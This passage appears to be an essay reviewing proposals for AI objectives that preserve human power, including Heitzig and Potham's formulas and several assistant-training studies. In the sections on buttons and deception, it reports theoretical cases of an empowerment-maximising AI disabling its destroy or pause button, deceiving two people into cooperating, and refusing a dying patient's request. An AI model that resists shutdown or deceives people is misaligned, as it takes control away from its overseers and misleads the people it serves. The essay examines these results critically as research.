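A restaurant menu shows how the proof works. A diner who can only have soup is as free as one who can only have fish. Adding rice to both menus keeps them equal, so soup and rice offer the same freedom as fish and rice. By the same reasoning, fish and rice offer the same freedom as fish and pasta. Any two menus with two dishes therefore offer equal freedom. Soup and rice also offer more freedom than soup alone, so adding fish to both shows that a menu with three dishes offers more freedom than one with two. Repeating these steps extends the result to menus of any length.

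The economist Amartya Sen objected that three terrible options are not as good as three excellent ones. One can reply that the axioms rank only freedom, and that another measure can determine how good the options are. Sen didn't accept this separation, because he thought that how much freedom people have depends partly on whether they can do things they have reason to value.

The objection also applies to Heitzig and Potham. When every goal is either certain or impossible, I is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so three terrible goals and three excellent ones both give 1.58 bits. They took inspiration from Sen's own capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. But they don't select the capabilities that matter, and they point out that a list of fundamental ones is hard to compile.

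Heitzig and Potham can partly defend counting, because people who have good options usually have the bad ones too. A healthy woman with savings can still sleep on a park bench, while a destitute woman can't book a hotel, so counting will normally put the first woman ahead. The defence fails when someone has many options and all of them are bad. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal on the list, so a state in which someone is being tortured must satisfy one of her possible goals.

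In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster (2010) ranks sets of options using a collection of preferences, and the results depend heavily on which preferences are included. With some collections, the method reduces to Pattanaik and Xu's counting, where every option has the same intrinsic value. With others, the options that a person wouldn't choose have no value. A designer who wants a result between these extremes has to decide which preferences are worth including.

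### Adding up people and years

An AI that affects many people also has to combine their power into one number. Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I)

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ at 1, each person adds 1 divided by the effective number of goals she can reach. Someone with two goals adds 0.5, someone with a hundred adds 0.01, and a lower sum is better. The people with the fewest options therefore have most influence on the result.

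Suppose three people can each choose between two goals, so the sum is 1.5. If an AI removes one person's choice, her term rises from 0.5 to 1, and a gain for only one of the others can't offset the increase. But if both of the others can now choose between five goals, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and the change counts as an improvement. A larger ξ gives more protection. With ξ at 3, seven people's gains can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. Protecting that choice against the gains of a million people would take a ξ of about 20.

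Heitzig and Potham chose a ξ of 1 in 2025 and linked it to the idea of minimal individual rights. They concede in the 2026 paper that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme. The formula still doesn't always favour equal shares. In one of their examples, a whole unit of some resource gives a person 1 bit of power, while half a unit gives only a quarter of a bit. The AI therefore gives the whole unit to one of two people instead of splitting it.

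Power also varies over time, and the future is uncertain. The quantity the AI finally tries to increase is

L = −log₂ E[(sum over future steps t of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−η × P))^ρ]

Here γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor, η penalises power that is high in some years and low in others, and ρ penalises uncertainty. An AI with a low γᵣ would let people use up a forest that their grandchildren will need. The AI usually chooses actions with a high L, but not always the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power.

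### Menus, buttons and a pill

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such an AI would do in several simple situations. An AI that maximised empowerment in the information-theoretic sense would offer people as many options as possible. Their AI would offer fewer, because people make more mistakes when they have too many options.

Suppose a woman is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. With ζ at 2, her power is highest with 19 options, at 2.40 bits, compared with 1.51 bits for 100 options. But with 19 options she gets what she wants only 53% of the time. With ζ at 3, her power is highest with 10 options, and she gets what she wants 69% of the time. Choosing ζ therefore means deciding how many mistakes are acceptable in exchange for more options.

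The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. In one calculation, a person wants either A or B, makes a mistake 10% of the time, and discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys her first order, her capability is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again when she contradicts herself, her capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay. The best policy is therefore to ask for one confirmation. Two confirmations came out best in the 2025 calculation because it left out the delay of the first attempt.

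An AI with a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable only the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently, while a pause would only interrupt it. In a numerical example from 2025, the AI's help lets a person reach the equivalent of 100 goals with certainty, and the AI expects her to press each working button with a probability of 1% per step. It disables both buttons if she could reach only about one goal without it, and otherwise disables just the destroy button. If the chance that she destroys it is instead 0.1% per step, it leaves both buttons working as long as she could reach at least 92 goals on her own.

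It is worrying that an AI built on a safety proposal might disable its own shutdown button. People most need to shut an AI down when its picture of the world is wrong, and an AI that overestimates its own usefulness would disable the button because of that error. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person can reach 100 goals with the AI and 90 without it. The AI then also disables the pause button if it expects her to use it more than about one step in eleven. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this behaviour is undesirable, since the AI resists only when this raises human power by its own measure.

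Another example from 2025 concerns a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes almost all the others. With 100 attainable goals and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would approve of withholding the pill from a healthy teenager. They disagree about a terminally ill patient who asks for the means to end her life, and an AI that follows the formula would refuse her too.

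The AI might also deceive people. In one game, two people each decide whether to cooperate. Each has a 3/4 chance of reaching her goal if both cooperate and a 1/6 chance if neither does. If only one cooperates, her chance is 1/3 and the other person is certain to succeed. The AI gets its best result by making each person falsely believe that the other will refuse. Both then cooperate, because a 1/3 chance is better than 1/6, and each ends up with a 3/4 chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. This penalty would discourage the lie, but only because a designer had decided that honesty matters.

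### Training assistants to empower their users

Several groups have trained assistants on measures of human power. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld with one simulated human, a key and a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door but couldn't open it. The robot didn't know which square and treated every open square as a possible goal. Its reward depended only on the human's power, with ζ at 2 and ξ at 1. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

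So an AI can help with a goal it knows nothing about. But the experiment didn't test the trade-offs that cause trouble for neutral measures, because opening the door helps with every goal on the other side and hurts hardly any, and nobody else was in the room.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on "effective empowerment", the information that a person's present action gives about later states, given how she and the assistant actually behave. One neural network learns to predict the future using her action, and another learns to do so without it. The assistant gets more reward the more her action improves the prediction.

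In the gridworld, a simulated human had to get past 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks, which the assistant could move. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as an older empowerment method, and with more blocks it did much better. The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring the human's reward | Older empowerment method | Random moves |
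|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

With simulated humans, the new method scored highest in every kitchen. But in two kitchens an assistant that moved at random did about as well as the one that inferred rewards, and in the third the random assistant did far better, so these scores are weak evidence against learning what people want.

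Myers and colleagues also proved that, for a sufficiently far-sighted assistant, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward the human can expect. The proof assumes that her possible rewards follow a uniform distribution over the states of the environment, which is the same kind of choice that POWER requires. This assumption doesn't fit people whose goals are concentrated on a few states, such as being with their families. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have fewer options for holidays. An assistant that protected their options might discourage them from starting a family.

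Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Much of a program is predictable, and typing the predictable parts gives the programmer little influence over the result. They therefore trained an assistant to supply the next stretch of code only as far as another model could readily predict it, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

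The first test gave assistants 554 programming problems, with a language model acting as the programmer. Training for empowerment raised the success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary training on the same kind of code. In the second test, 18 people tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One, the baseline, was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time.

| | Empowerment | Baseline |
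|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In the study, 78% of participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. It made shorter suggestions less often, and people kept more of what they accepted. This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that it gave programmers more power. Sharma and colleagues warn that training an AI for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's power in the long run, and no participant used either assistant for more than 15 minutes. The assistant also learned indirectly about people's aims, because a model can predict a stretch of code only if it has been trained on what programmers usually write.

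These assistants each serve one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving her colleagues nowhere to meet. In their gridworlds, an assistant moved boxes to increase its user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued her own goals. They compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant with her empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

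The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated rooms, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues argue that measures of reachable states can miss this kind of loss. For example, a bystander may still get through a corridor because someone else happens to clear it, even though nothing she does makes any difference.

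Adding the bystander to the formula would help, but the designer would have to decide how much gain to the user would justify a given loss to the bystander. Myers and colleagues warn that a designer could also reverse the sign of the objective and use an assistant to weaken political opponents.

### Which people, which goals

Heitzig and Potham don't present their measure as free of values. They begin from the view that people have a duty to empower others, and they call γ, γᵣ, ζ, ξ, η and ρ "normative parameters". They ask the narrower question of whether an AI can be safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals.

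The AI still needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. Heitzig and Potham include habits, social norms and people's expectations of each other, and acknowledge that these parts depend on meaning as well as structure. The model can also let people's rationality vary with their circumstances, which gives the AI a reason to prefer circumstances in which they make fewer mistakes. That seems helpful in an air traffic control tower, but at a wedding it might give the AI a reason to stop guests from drinking.

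The list of goals matters even more. Suppose a prisoner has a television with 1,000 channels, and a designer lists watching each channel as a separate goal. She then has almost 10 bits of power, while a free woman without a television who can travel to 30 towns has about 4.9. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that some goals come in many more variations than others and that someone could manipulate the list. It suggests treating every state as a goal instead, so that nobody has to write a separate list.

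As with POWER, the result then depends on how finely the AI's model of the world is divided into states. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals because they are too specific and the results change when the model becomes more detailed. They now say that independent critics should test the level of detail and the choice of goals, among other things, because a convenient but inaccurate choice could lead the AI into wishful thinking.

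Heitzig and Potham also expect disputes about who counts as human. These disputes are serious because every person adds a positive amount to the sum in the formula for P. Two people with ten goals each give a P of 2.32, and a third person with ten goals lowers it to 1.74. If a designer removes people from the list when they die, killing the third person would count as an improvement. Their formal model avoids this by keeping a fixed list, but that list has to include people who don't exist yet, or the AI will ignore their power. How the designer handles these future people determines whether a birth counts as a gain, a loss or nothing.

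Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from language models, which have learned from text what people tend to want. The AI wouldn't need data about any particular person, but its measure of power would still reflect human values in the aggregate. They also suggest letting the AI weight each goal by how likely a person is to have it, updating the weights as it observes her. Depending on the weights, the AI could range from only protecting her options to being an ordinary assistant that tries to do what she wants. Such weights would answer Sen's objection, since hardly anyone wants the terrible options. They would also let the AI distinguish the woman's sister from the lawnmowers, but it would have to learn what the woman cares about to do so.
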